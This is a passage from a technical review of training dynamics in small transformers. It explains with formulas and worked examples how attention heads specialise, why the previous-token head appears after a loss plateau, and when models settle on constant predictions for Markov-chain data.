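Stage one selects lag three alone, though it would select the true parents if the error rate were above about 15%. With only that lag, the model's loss cannot fall below 0.471 even in a very long sequence, whereas matching on both parents would allow 0.325. The penalty comes from the nearly uniform attention at the start of training. Chen and colleagues justify it by the scarcity of exact matches in finite sequences, but $\tilde I$ does not contain the sequence length, so the penalty is just as strong when matches are plentiful.

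The theorem also assumes most of the division of work between heads. Head $h$ must favour lag $h$ from the start, which Chen and colleagues describe as slightly breaking the symmetry. For three heads, their condition requires each head to start with at least 98.9% of its weight on its own lag, even in the most favourable case. Their experiment started at about 91%. Training in this model therefore determines which copies matter and sharpens them, but does not determine which head copies which parent.

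The theorem also improves on the single-parent result by not requiring a uniformly drawn last token. In the staged experiment, with three tokens, sequences of length 100 and parents at lags one and two, the network selected the right pair, and the unused third head barely changed. Chen and colleagues then trained all the parts together and added query, key and value matrices for token content to the first layer. The pair of lags two and three dominated at first. The true pair later overtook it and the loss fell sharply, although the true pair's share levelled off at about 0.6. The query and key matrices ended up close to zero, so the first layer relied on position even though it could have used content.

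### Head collapse

The problem of identical heads is the starting point for Cheng and colleagues, who study general graphs with $k$ parents per position. They first consider an objective that rewards each head for attending to informative positions:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\sum_{i,j}w^{(\ell)}_{ij}\,I(s_i;s_j).$$

The mutual information is the same for every head, so all heads put their full weight on the same parent, the most informative one. Cheng and colleagues call this head collapse. On a graph of ten positions, two heads trained this way learned identical patterns and recovered only one parent per position.

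Their remedy is to give each head a different measure, which they call kernel-guided mutual information. Let $\pi^\ell(s'\mid s)$ be the probability that the child is $s'$ when its $\ell$-th parent is $s$, averaged over the other parents. The version based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\tilde I^{\,\ell}_{ij}=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'}\mu(s)\,\pi^\ell(s'\mid s)\,\log\frac{P_{ij}(s,s')}{\mu(s)\mu(s')}\Big].$$

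The measure scores how well the tokens at positions $j$ and $i$ fit the joint distribution of the $\ell$-th parent and its child. An average log-probability is highest when the model distribution equals the true one, so the measure is largest when $j$ is the $\ell$-th parent. Cheng and colleagues prove that gradient ascent then makes every head attend to its own parent, even if all heads start with zero scores. The time needed grows like $kT^2\log T$ divided by the gap between the best and second-best positions.

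The chi-squared version of the measure simplifies to

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'}\frac{\pi^\ell(s'\mid s)}{\mu(s')}P_{ij}(s,s')\Big]-1,$$

which is the single-parent signal $g_{ij}$ with $\pi^\ell$ in place of $\pi$. It does not always separate the heads. Suppose a child has two independent parents, all tokens are $+1$ or $-1$, and the child's correlation is 0.6 with one parent and 0.3 with the other. The transition table is the same in all sequences.

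| Measure | Head | Score of the strong parent | Score of the weak parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | for the strong parent | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Chi-squared | for the weak parent | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| KL | for the strong parent | 0.193 | 0.139 |
| KL | for the weak parent | −0.015 | 0.046 |

Under the chi-squared version, both heads would choose the strong parent. If the signs of the two correlations varied independently between sequences, the 0.18s would average to zero and the heads would separate. Cheng and colleagues recovered the full graph with both versions in experiments with one fixed transition table, but they prove recovery only for the KL version.

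The new measure changes the training objective as well as the analysis. The model is a single attention layer that does not predict tokens. A separate procedure estimates all the information values from data, and gradient ascent then moves each head's weight to the position with the highest value. Since head $\ell$ receives the values for parent $\ell$, the objective assigns the parents to the heads in advance. The theorem therefore does not explain why heads separate under the next-token loss. It also requires the parents to affect the child differently. If the child depended only on the sum of its two parents, and the parents were interchangeable, the two heads would have the same objective again.

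Heads that collapse under the summed objective may not collapse in ordinary training, because the summed objective treats each head separately, whereas the next-token loss depends on what the heads copy together. Nichani and colleagues used the next-token loss, and their heads learned to attend to different parents.

### One parent after another

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, follow heads from a nearly identical start until they separate, using the ordinary loss. In their task, groups of earlier positions differ in importance:

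$$x_t\sim\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{h}A_k\sum_{i\in I_k}\alpha_i\,x_{t-i}\Big).$$

Each $x$ is a one-hot token vector, and $I_k$ is a group of lags. A larger matrix $A_k$ gives its group more influence. The matrices are the same in all sequences, so the model can store them in its weights, and one attention layer is enough. In the main experiment, 12 lags formed three groups of four, and the nearest group had the most influence.

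All three heads first attended mainly to the nearest group. One head then moved to the second group, and eventually each group had its own head. As the attention changed, the predictions first came close to those of a model with access to only the previous four tokens, and then to those of a model with access to the previous eight. The same progression occurred when the order of importance was reversed. With equally influential groups, the network learned one group first, then the other two together.

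To explain the initial competition, Yüksel and colleagues analyse a regression version with one position per group. Head $n$ has a value matrix $V_n$ and an attention vector $a_n$, and apart from a constant, the loss is

$$\frac12\Big\|\sum_{k}m_k\,V_k^\star\otimes e_k-\sum_{n}V_n\otimes a_n\Big\|^2 .$$

Here $m_k$ is the strength of pattern $k$, $V_k^\star$ its normalised matrix and $e_k$ the one-hot vector of its position. The $V_k^\star$ are mutually orthogonal. When the value matrices are near zero and attention is uniform, each head's value matrix $V_n$ starts to grow in proportion to $\sum_k m_kV_k^\star$. This growth pulls the head's attention towards position $k$ with a force proportional to $m_k^2$. For strengths 4, 2 and 1, the forces are in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1 and are the same for all heads.

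If the heads are exactly equal and start with no preference for a weaker pattern, each one converges to the strongest pattern and contributes an equal share of that pattern's value matrix. With strengths 4, 2 and 1, the loss falls from 10.5 to 2.5 and stops there. In an experiment where all attention scores started at zero, the heads likewise learned only the first pattern. If the heads instead differ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the difference grows at most exponentially, so they stay close for a time at least proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

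When one head shifts from the first position to the second, its value matrix changes before its attention does, because small changes in the scores have little effect on a softmax that is already sharp. The head starts to apply the second pattern's matrix while it still attends to the first position, which adds an error to the prediction. The other heads cancel this error by learning the opposite value. The cancellation fades as the shifting head's attention moves to the second position. Yüksel and colleagues also found these opposite values in a minimal transformer trained on the original task.

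The convergence theorem for this step requires the departing head to favour the second pattern over the later ones in both its values and its attention. It also assumes that the head's attention stays away from the first position. A suitable small perturbation can satisfy the initial conditions, but the theorem does not show that random differences between heads will produce one.

The amount of training data also affected how far the sequence went. With small datasets, the checkpoint with the best validation loss used only the most important groups. In a run with 600 samples, even a model that had begun to overfit placed little attention on the third group.

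Something similar happens when the transition table changes with every sequence. Edelman and colleagues trained attention-only transformers with three heads per layer on trigrams. The loss had long plateaus, during which the predictions resembled first unigram and then bigram predictions, before the models reached the optimal trigram solution.

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) explains part of this pattern by constructing parameters that compute shorter n-grams in a simplified disentangled transformer. These parameters are near-stationary points, since the gradient of the population loss at them goes to zero as the sequence length and the size of the parameters go to infinity. Sharp attention contributes to the small gradients because when a head puts 99.9% of its attention on one position, the derivative of that attention weight with respect to its score is about 0.001.

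The evidence that training passes near a point with a small gradient comes from training curves such as those of Edelman and colleagues, since the small gradient alone does not imply it. The theorem also applies to the usual loss averaged over sequences of different lengths. The gradients from long sequences vanish, so any remaining gradient must come mainly from short ones.

### A solved case of specialisation by content

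Heads can also divide work by token content. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, solve a model in which position carries no information. Each sequence consists of random vectors of dimension $D$, and a hidden signal shifts one of them, chosen at random. The model must return the shifted vector. Each head scores a vector by its inner product with a trainable vector $k_h$, and the model averages the heads' outputs.

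In the main example, the signal has a constant part along one direction and, along a second direction, a part whose sign changes from sequence to sequence. A head that leans towards one sign finds the shifted vector more easily in sequences with that sign, so two heads that lean in opposite directions can divide the two cases between them.

For large $D$, a few order parameters describe the whole training process: the overlap of each head with each signal direction, and the size of the parts of the heads outside these directions. All heads first align with the constant direction, in a time that does not grow with $D$. Their initial overlaps with the second direction are random and only of order $1/\sqrt D$. These overlaps grow roughly like $e^{c\tau}/\sqrt D$, where $\tau$ is training time and $c$ is a constant, so they become large after a time of about $(\ln D)/2c$. This matches the $\log(1/\varepsilon)$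 scaling of Yüksel and colleagues, with $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt D$. In a simulation with two heads and $D=10{,}000$, the heads began to align with the constant direction after about one unit of time and to specialise after about ten.

The heads need on the order of $D$ examples to learn the common direction and $D\log D$ to begin specialising. The proof of the second phase assumes small starting weights and a weak constant signal, but simulations show the same two phases for larger values.

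Sagitova and colleagues prove that ordinary softmax attention is generally suboptimal in this model because heads that remain poorly specialised still add noise to the average. Normalising the weights jointly across all heads allows the model to reach the lowest possible error, because a head with no good match can then contribute little.

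## Why the previous-token head appears after a plateau

When a small transformer learns Markov chains from scratch, its loss usually falls quickly, hardly changes for a long time and then falls again. The previous-token head forms around the second fall. Most of the proofs described so far cannot explain this timing, because they assume the layers are trained one at a time. Edelman and colleagues trained both layers of an attention-only transformer together, on sequences of 100 tokens. The model's predictions started out uniform, soon came close to those of the in-context unigram predictor, stayed there for a long plateau and then switched abruptly to bigram prediction. Runs with ten random seeds went through the same phases, though the timing of the final switch varied somewhat. A one-layer transformer never did noticeably better than unigram prediction, even with eight times as much training.

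### Two gradient steps in a linear model

To see which layer learns first, Edelman and colleagues analysed a smaller model without a softmax. From here on, $N$ is the length of the sequence and $t$ is training time. The model's score for the next token $s'$ is

$$f(s')=\sum_{i\le N}\mathbf 1\{s_i=s'\}\sum_{m\ge 0}v_m\,W(s_N,s_{i-m}).$$

The vector $v$ represents the first layer and has one entry per offset, while the matrix $W$ represents the second layer and has one entry per pair of tokens. If $v$ is 1 at offset one and zero elsewhere, and $W$ is the identity, the score counts the bigrams that start with the current token. If $v$ is 1 at offset zero and all entries of $W$ are equal, the score counts single tokens.

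All entries start at the same constant. For two states with uniformly drawn transition rows, the first gradient step raises the diagonal of $W$ about four times as much as the other entries, so the second layer immediately starts to match identical tokens. The same step raises $v$ at offset $m$ in proportion to $(N-m)(N-m+1)$, which is largest at offset zero and falls smoothly with distance. While $W$ is constant, the identity of the copied token does not affect the score, so the gradient cannot favour the previous token.

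The second step does favour offset one, because $W$ now rewards matches. In long sequences, the additional push on $v$ is 0.125 at offset one and 0.102 at offset zero, in common units. (A sign error in the published proof gives a smaller value for offset one, but the corrected value supports the paper's conclusion.) The push is also larger at odd offsets than at even ones because, as in the earlier two-state example, chains that tend to repeat and chains that tend to alternate largely cancel at even offsets. Edelman and colleagues saw the same pattern in the full transformer's position scores shortly before the second fall in the loss, even though only offset one is useful.

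They also proved that two steps can be enough to reach the bigram solution, but the second step needs strong weight decay and data only from chains in which both states are equally common and the switching probability is close to one half. The learning rate in that step is larger than in the first by a factor of order $N$.

### Whether the unigram solution causes the delay

The first gradient step suggests how a model could get stuck. If $W$ changes slowly, $v$ moves towards offset zero while $W$ is still nearly constant, which is the unigram solution. Edelman and colleagues believe that something similar happens in the transformer. However, when they trained the linear model, it spent little or no time near the unigram solution.

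The main evidence comes from changing the training data. The experiments used a family of two-state priors. At one end, the two transition rows are nearly equal, so token frequencies are almost all a model needs. At the other, both states are about equally common in every chain, so the frequencies carry almost no information. Transformers trained at the second end learned faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original prior. This agrees with the gradient calculation, in which the strong preference for offset zero disappears for such chains.

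But the comparison also changes the strength of the bigram signal. In a two-state chain, the chi-squared mutual information between neighbours is $\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the probability of A after A minus the probability of A after B. It averages 1/6 when the rows of the transition matrix are drawn uniformly, roughly 1/3 when unigram frequencies are uninformative, and about 0.01 when they are almost sufficient for prediction. The models that learned fastest were therefore also trained on the data with the strongest bigram signal. The experiment is consistent with interference from the unigram solution but does not isolate it.

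### Reducing the transformer to two numbers

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) explains the plateau without such interference. The paper also studies training on a finite set of chains, which a network can memorise, but its theory of the plateau assumes a new chain for every sequence.

Their reduced model keeps the softmax in both attention layers and uses relative position biases. The prior treats all tokens alike, so each token–token matrix reduces to a single number, the advantage of a match over a mismatch. The final prediction is a weighted average of four simpler ones:

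- the last token itself, with weight $w_A$,
- the first layer's output at the last position, with weight $w_B$,
- the average of the tokens that the second layer attends to, with weight $w_C$,
- the average of the first layer's outputs at those positions, with weight $w_D$.

Apart from the position biases, this leaves eight free numbers. In training runs that began with all attention scores at zero, only two attention parameters grew noticeably. One is $\delta$, the first-layer bias towards the previous token. The other is $\beta$, the strength with which the second layer matches the current token against what the first layer has copied. Position $i$ gives its predecessor the weight

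$$\frac{e^\delta}{i+e^\delta-1}$$

and every other position up to its own the weight $1/(i+e^\delta-1)$. The second layer then weights position $i$ in proportion to $e^{\beta q_i}$, where $q_i$ is the share of the current token in what position $i$ has copied. When $\beta$ and $\delta$ are both large and $w_C=1$, this is the bigram circuit.

At the start, $w_A$ falls quickly to zero because repeating the last token is a poor prediction on average. The other three predictions are nearly identical because uniform attention turns each into the token frequencies. The model therefore soon settles at $\beta=\delta=0$ and $w_B=w_C=w_D=1/3$, which is unigram prediction, a solution it does not need to learn because uniform attention already computes it.

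### An apparent saddle

Suppose that every average over many tokens equals its long-run value. With $\delta=0$, the first layer then writes the same frequencies $\mu$ at every position. All positions match the current token equally well, so a change in $\beta$ has no effect. With $\beta=0$, the second layer attends uniformly whatever the first layer has copied, so a change in $\delta$ has no effect either. The loss changes only through the product of the two:

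$$L\approx L_{\text{unigram}}-\kappa\,\beta\delta,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=\kappa\delta,\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}=\kappa\beta .$$

This makes the origin a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although the loss falls in some directions. Under these equations, $\beta+\delta$ grows exponentially while $\beta-\delta$ shrinks, so the sign of its tiny random starting value would decide the outcome. About half of all runs would move towards negative $\beta$ and $\delta$. Moving in this direction barely reduces the loss, because the weight on the previous token can fall only from $1/i$ to zero. In practice, the networks consistently learned the bigram solution.

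The argument fails because averages in a finite sequence deviate slightly from their long-run values, and these deviations are related to the next token. Gibson and colleagues find two such effects, both of which push training towards the circuit.

**The push on $\delta$.** The first layer's output at the last position contributes directly to the prediction, through $w_B$. Raising $\delta$ gives more weight there to the second-to-last token, $s_{N-1}$. This helps if the chain tends to return to the token it held two steps earlier. By Bayes' rule, $P(s_{N-1}=s'\mid s_N=s)=\pi(s\mid s')\mu(s')/\mu(s)$, and differentiating the loss gives

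$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial\delta}\approx\frac{w_B}{N}\,F_1,\qquad F_1=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'}\pi(s'\mid s)\,\pi(s\mid s')\Big]-1 .$$

The sum is the total of all tokens' two-step return probabilities. If successive tokens were independent, it would equal one, so $F_1$ measures the excess over chance. For ten tokens and uniformly drawn rows, this excess is $9/110\approx0.08$. The previous-token head thus starts to form because the previous token is itself a weak guess at the next one. The finished circuit does not use this route.

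**The push on $\beta$.** This push comes from the same imbalance in the first layer's running averages that teaches the second layer to match a trigger in the analysis by Bietti and colleagues. If position $i$ comes just after an occurrence of the current token, that occurrence contributes $1/i$ of the average there, so likely successors match slightly better than other positions do. In a Markov chain this happens throughout the sequence, and the contributions add up to the harmonic number $H_N=\sum_{i=1}^N 1/i\approx\ln N+0.58$:

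$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta}\approx\frac{w_C H_N}{N}\,I,\qquad I=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_s\mu(s)^2\Big(\sum_{s'}\frac{\pi(s'\mid s)^2}{\mu(s')}-1\Big)\Big].$$

$I$ is the same expression as the parent's signal in the causal-graph analysis, but with the last token drawn from $\mu$ instead of uniformly. It is therefore positive whenever the next token depends on the current one.

A positive $\delta$ raises the weight on the previous token from $1/i$ to about $(1+\delta)/i$, and the push on $\beta$ grows by the same factor. Near the plateau, the loss is therefore

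$$L\approx L_{\text{unigram}}-\frac{I H_N}{3N}\,\beta(1+\delta)-\frac{F_1}{3N}\,\delta .$$

The saddle term $\beta\delta$ is still there, with the same coefficient as the push on $\beta$. To lowest order,

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{I H_N}{3N},\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx\frac{F_1}{3N}.$$

The factor of three comes from the equal mixture weights. If the readout used only the second layer's average of tokens from the start, $\beta$ would grow three times as fast, but $\delta$ would have no gradient of its own.

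These formulas leave out some smaller terms. One of them measures how often tokens repeat, and its sign depends on the prior. Gibson and colleagues found it negligible for uniformly drawn rows but could not prove that it is never negative. With the two chains used earlier, this term would reverse the direction in which $\beta$ first moves if more than 80% of sequences came from the chain that mostly switches.

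### The two-state chain

When the two chains are equally common, with $\lambda=0.6$ in half of the sequences and $-0.6$ in the other half, the repetition term cancels. Both states have frequency ½, so $F_1=\lambda^2=0.36$ and $I=\lambda^2/2=0.18$. For $N=256$, $H_N\approx6.12$, and the initial speeds are

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{0.18\times6.12}{768}\approx0.00144,\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx\frac{0.36}{768}\approx0.00047 .$$

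$\beta$ grows about three times as fast as $\delta$. The table gives the time $\beta$ would need to reach 1 at its initial speed.

| Length $N$ | $H_N$ | $d\beta/dt$ | $d\delta/dt$ | Time for $\beta$ to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 6.12 | 0.00144 | 0.00047 | 697 |
| 512 | 6.82 | 0.00080 | 0.00023 | 1,252 |
| 1,024 | 7.51 | 0.00044 | 0.00012 | 2,273 |

Doubling the sequence length $N$ makes the plateau about 1.8 times as long. It doesn't fully double because the harmonic sum in the gradient on $\beta$ grows with $N$, so the gradient shrinks more slowly than $1/N$.

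The product term shortens these times somewhat. With it included, $\beta$ reaches 1 after about 560 units for $N=256$, when $\delta$ is about 0.63. According to the formula, the loss has fallen by less than 0.003 by then, while the gap between unigram prediction and the best possible loss is 0.193. The loss curve therefore still looks flat, even though both parameters have been growing steadily.

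The loss falls steeply because of the softmax. At position 100, the previous token has 1% of the first-layer weight when $\delta=0$, 2.7% when $\delta=1$ and 60% when $\delta=5$. As $\delta$ grows, the first layer's output gets closer to a pure copy of the previous token. This strengthens the gradient of $\beta$, so $\beta$ grows faster, which strengthens the gradient of $\delta$. Gibson and colleagues plotted the loss against both parameters, choosing the best mixture weights at each point. In their plot, the loss is nearly flat around the origin, slopes gently down towards positive values and drops off a cliff where $\beta$ and $\delta$ are of order one.

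The formulas also apply to the data comparison by Edelman and colleagues. For any two-state chain, $F_1$ is the average of $\lambda^2$, and $I$ is the average of $2\lambda^2\mu(\mathrm A)\mu(\mathrm B)$. Both are at least about twice as large for the chains with uninformative frequencies as for uniformly drawn rows. The theory therefore predicts faster learning on those chains even if the unigram solution does not interfere.

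### Testing the two pushes

The theory attributes the first growth of $\delta$ to the relation between the second-to-last token and the next one. Gibson and colleagues removed this relation by redrawing the second-to-last token after generating each sequence, which leaves the longer-range statistics intact. $F_1$ is then effectively zero, and $\delta$ can grow only through its coupling to $\beta$:

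$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx\frac{I H_N}{3N}\,\beta,\qquad \beta\propto t\quad\Rightarrow\quad\delta\propto t^2 .$$

In the two-state example, $\delta$ should reach 0.057 after 100 time units with the original data but only 0.010 with the altered data. By 200 units, $\delta$ should have quadrupled with the altered data.

Simulations of the reduced model with ten states showed the predicted difference. In both cases $\beta$ grew linearly in $t$, while $\delta$ grew linearly on the original data and quadratically on the altered data. In the altered runs, $\delta$ fluctuated until $\beta$ had become noticeable. The network still learned the circuit on the altered data, so the direct push on $\delta$ helps but is not necessary.

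Because $\beta$ grows faster, it largely determines the length of the plateau, which should be proportional to $N/\log N$. The measured times followed this scaling in the reduced model, with and without the direct push on $\delta$. They also followed it in a two-layer transformer with relative position biases and no feed-forward block between the attention layers, trained only on the last prediction. The scaling fails in some standard architectures, such as those with rotary encodings.

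Language models are trained to predict the next token at every position, so each sequence also contributes many shorter contexts, where the gradient on $\beta$ is larger. Averaging $H_n/n$ over all lengths up to $N$ gives a plateau length of about $2N/(\log N)^2$. At $N=256$, the average gradient is about three times the gradient at full length.

The causal-graph proof allows a much longer training time, at least of order $N^{3.5}\log N$. But in its setting, the match strength stays tiny while the first layer learns, and positions do not share a bias.

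### A quadratic wait in a recall task

The circuit takes longer to form in the item–label task of Muşat and colleagues, where $L$ pairs precede the query item. Each label's position vector is a fixed transformation of its item's position vector, so the first layer can learn to link the two. Both attention layers use softmax, the readout is linear, and the loss is the squared error of the returned vector.

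If all weights start at zero and the data distribution does not change when the vectors are rotated, the population gradient keeps every weight matrix in a simple form. With vectors of dimension $D$, the model has $28D^2$ weights, but only 19 combinations of them ever change. In experiments, three of these did nearly all the work:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to its item in the first layer,
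- $\beta$ matches the query with the copied items in the second layer,
- $\gamma$ outputs the token that the second layer retrieves.

Training only these three gave almost the same curves as training everything, and the circuit even formed slightly earlier. Muşat and colleagues then proved that, when the vectors are orthonormal and the query always comes from the last pair, $\gamma$ becomes large first, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$. The first takes time of order $L$, and the other two take time of order $L^2$.

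The reason for $\gamma$ is the simplest. At first, the second layer returns the average of all tokens, and the correct label makes up about $1/(2L)$ of it. The gradient of $\gamma$ is therefore of order $1/L$, and $\gamma$ reaches one half after about $0.7L$ time units. This barely improves the prediction. With 100 pairs, outputting the average instead of zero lowers the squared error by only about 0.5%.

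The gradient of $\beta$ is initially of order $1/L^2$ because it contains two factors of about $1/(2L)$. The first is the correct item's share of what the first layer writes at its label under uniform attention. The second is the second layer's initial weight on that label, which enters the gradient because a softmax weight changes in proportion to its own size. The first layer has no useful gradient until $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have grown, but then its gradient is strong, so $\alpha$ grows soon after. The model resembles the altered Markov data in this respect because its three parameters include no direct route from the first layer to the output.

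Two assumptions account for most of the difference from $N/\log N$. The first is that the answer is always at the end of the context, where the running average contains the least of the matching item. If the query could come from any pair, averaging $1/i$ over positions would add a factor of $\log L$ to the gradient. The second assumption, squared error, matters more. In the Markov model, the loss is the logarithm of a probability, so its gradient is divided by the probability the model gives the right answer. In the recall task, this probability would be about $1/(2L)$, so dividing by it would increase the gradient by a factor of order $L$.

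| Task | Loss | Position of the answer | Push on $\beta$ | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | squared error | last pair | $1/L^2$ | $L^2$ |
| Recall | squared error | any pair | $(\log L)/L^2$ | $L^2/\log L$ |
| Recall | log loss | last pair | $1/L$ | $L$ |
| Recall | log loss | any pair | $(\log L)/L$ | $L/\log L$ |
| Markov chain | log loss | after each earlier occurrence | $(\log N)/N$ | $N/\log N$ |

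Muşat and colleagues proved the first row, and Gibson and colleagues derived the last. The middle three rows are estimates rather than theorems. They apply the same first-order count to the recall task, with Gibson's averaged readout for the log loss. With both assumptions changed, the recall task scales the same way as the Markov chain, so the quadratic law is not a general property of induction heads.

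*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and Hill, 2024) provides independent experimental evidence that several parts must develop together. By holding selected activations fixed throughout training on synthetic data, the study identified three subcircuits whose interaction drives induction heads to form. These subcircuits also help explain why the timing of the sudden change depends on the data.

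### Competition from memorised pairs

The argument that symmetry confines training to a few dimensions also covers a wider class of tasks. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) consider contexts made of short blocks of tokens, with random gaps between their positions. These tasks include item–label recall, in-context n-grams and tasks that require several lookups in a row. Some tokens have a fixed partner that a model can memorise, while rare tokens get new embeddings for every sequence.

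Each allowed direction in weight space corresponds to a simple operation, such as attending to the previous position or outputting a token that a certain head has retrieved. By the theorem, weights that start as a combination of these directions remain one under gradient descent on the population loss. The theorem assumes orthonormal embeddings, fixed value matrices that write into separate subspaces, and a single trainable matrix for each head's queries and keys. It does not show that weights starting elsewhere move towards these directions, although they did in the experiments.

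For two layers with one head each, there are 28 directions, and learning concentrated on four. Three form the induction head. The fourth outputs the memorised partner of the current token without using the context. It grows first, since it needs only one change to the output matrix, and it leaves less for the induction head to learn. Once the model answers a query correctly from memory, its loss on that query is close to zero, and so is the gradient. If $f_r$ is the share of queries with rare tokens, and $f_v$ the share of common-token queries whose answer differs from the memorised partner, the induction head's gradient shrinks to a fraction

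$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v$$

of its original size. With both shares at 10%, the fraction is 0.19. If it stayed constant, the circuit would take about five times as long to form.

Memorising pairs is a clearer example than the unigram plateau of a simple solution delaying a better one. Memorised pairs bring the loss close to zero on many queries, whereas unigram prediction leaves a large error on every sequence with strong dependence between neighbours. Learning starts slowly in the model of Gibson and colleagues because gradients are weak under uniform attention, not because a competing solution has removed them.

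Repetition within the context has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears $b$ times among $n$ blocks, and $n$ is much larger than $b$, the gradient of the induction head is proportional to $b$, because each copy adds the same useful signal and the unrelated blocks add none on average. Repetition in real training data seems to have a similar effect. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that the frequency and reliability of repeated token pairs strongly affect whether induction heads form, and that a simple equation with batch size and context size predicts when the heads appear, regardless of model size.

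With a third attention layer, the copying head and the matching head can occupy layers one and two, one and three, or two and three. Musat and colleagues varied the initial values of two match strengths in such a network and recorded which circuit formed. Small changes could switch which one formed, particularly when the competing circuits needed the same layer for different purposes. The circuit with the largest initial weight did not always form. For example, a larger match strength in layer two could favour the circuit in layers one and three, because that circuit and the one in layers one and two both use the previous-token head in layer one.

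## When training settles on a different solution

In most of the tasks discussed so far, the network has to infer from the context something that changes from sequence to sequence, such as the transition probabilities or the trigger pairs. If the weights can store everything the task requires, training may never produce a previous-token head. In other cases the second layer learns to use the head only after a long delay, or the head ends up in a circuit that is not an induction circuit.

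### One chain for all sequences

If every sequence comes from the same first-order chain, the weights can store its transition probabilities, so attention to earlier tokens adds nothing.

In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on two-state Markov chains. Let $p$ be the probability of moving from state 0 to state 1, and $q$ the probability of moving back. With $p=0.2$ and $q=0.3$, the model learned the correct probabilities, but the attention output was only about 1% as large as the vector that entered the feed-forward layer.

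With $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$, the same model's predictions did not depend on its input. At every position, it assigned state 1 a probability of $p/(p+q)=0.385$, the state's long-run frequency. The loss of this constant prediction is 0.666, compared with 0.619 for the true transition probabilities. Makkuva and colleagues prove that this solution is a local minimum whenever $p+q>1$ and the model uses weight tying, a common design in which the token embeddings also serve as the output weights.

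Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Local to Global*, explain how training gets there. Trained weight matrices had a simple rank-one form, so they reduced the model to an embedding size $e$ and a feed-forward strength $w$, with the attention output set to zero. When the current token is 1 instead of 0, the logit of a next 1 changes by

$$g=e^2(1+2w|w|),\qquad\text{and the correct change is}\qquad g^\star=\log\frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{pq}.$$

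For $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$, $g^\star=-1.39$, because a 1 makes another 1 less likely. But tied weights multiply the embedding by itself, so the direct path can only make a token more likely to repeat. The feed-forward layer has to reverse the sign, which requires $w<-0.707$. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{de}{dt}=-2e(1+2w|w|)\,L'(g),\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=-4e^2|w|\,L'(g).$$

Near the origin, $g$ is above $g^\star$ and $L'(g)$ is positive, so $e$ shrinks towards zero. The speed of $w$ contains the factor $e^2|w|$, so $w$ hardly moves while this happens. Once $e$ is zero, both gradients vanish and the prediction stays constant.

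To escape, $w$ has to fall below $-0.707$ before $e$ disappears. From a start with $-0.707<w<0$, this happens only if

$$|e|>\sqrt{w^2-\log|w|-0.847}.$$

The embedding must be larger than 1.21 when $w$ starts at $-0.1$, but only larger than 0.31 when $w$ starts at $-0.5$. If $w$ starts at zero or above, it cannot become negative, and training always ends at the constant prediction. When $p+q<1$, the loss also has bad local minima, but they lie at $w<-0.707$, and training from small random weights reaches the correct solution.

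The full one-layer model behaved as these calculations predicted. With $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$, training from the usual small random weights converged to the constant prediction. Training reached the optimal loss when all embedding coordinates started at 0.5 and the two feed-forward matrices started at constant values of 1 and −1. The theory is less complete once attention is included. Makkuva and colleagues prove that a version with simplified linear attention always converges to a stationary point, but they determine only by experiment which starting weights lead to which solution.

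Two changes to the architecture also remove the problem. The first is to untie the weights, which lets the input and output vectors point in opposite directions and turns the bad minimum into a saddle point. Models trained this way always found the correct probabilities. The second is to use two or more layers. These models also always found the correct probabilities, even with tied weights, though their loss first stayed for a while at the level of a model that always predicts the long-run token frequencies. A plateau at this level can therefore occur in a task that needs no previous-token head.

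### When the chain has a longer memory

A second-order chain can make the head necessary. In the version that Makkuva and colleagues tested, the next token depends only on the token just before the current one, so attention one place back would be enough. Yet the models predicted the long-run frequencies, even when $p+q<1$, with or without weight tying and at every depth tested.

Restricting attention to a window of recent tokens solved this. A one-layer model learned the correct probabilities with windows of up to about 50 tokens but failed with a window of 100. Deeper models failed at shorter windows. A possible reason is that, in the gradient formulas for first-layer attention, a score's gradient is proportional to its current weight. If attention starts out uniform, the parent gets 2% of the weight in a window of 50, but only 0.1% at position 1,000 with the full causal mask.

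*Studying Transformer Behavior Under Markovian Input* (Soltan Mohammadi, 2026) extends the theorems about the correct solution, the bad minimum and the saddle point to second-order chains and to transformers without feed-forward layers. The thesis's experiments used general second-order chains, in which the next token depends on both of the previous two. With a window of two, the predictions closely matched the true probabilities, but with longer windows they fluctuated and drifted away from them. The theorems describe the loss surface but not how training moves across it, so they do not explain the effect of the window.

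Longer training may also help. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, found that two-layer models with one head per layer eventually learned chains in which the next token depends on the last four tokens, and three-layer models learned chains in which it depends on the last eight. However, they drew a new chain for every sequence, which makes a constant prediction far from optimal. The result therefore does not show that longer training would help a model that gets stuck when trained on one fixed chain.

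### A fixed rule mixed with an in-context rule

Real text contains both kinds of regularity. Bietti and colleagues found that global bigrams came first in their experiments, and Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, prove a similar order for a simplified model. Their target combines a fixed 4-gram, which predicts from the last three tokens in the same way in every sequence, with an in-context bigram. Training passes through four phases:

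1. The model learns most of the 4-gram part.
2. The error on the in-context part stays almost unchanged.
3. The induction head emerges.
4. Both parts converge.

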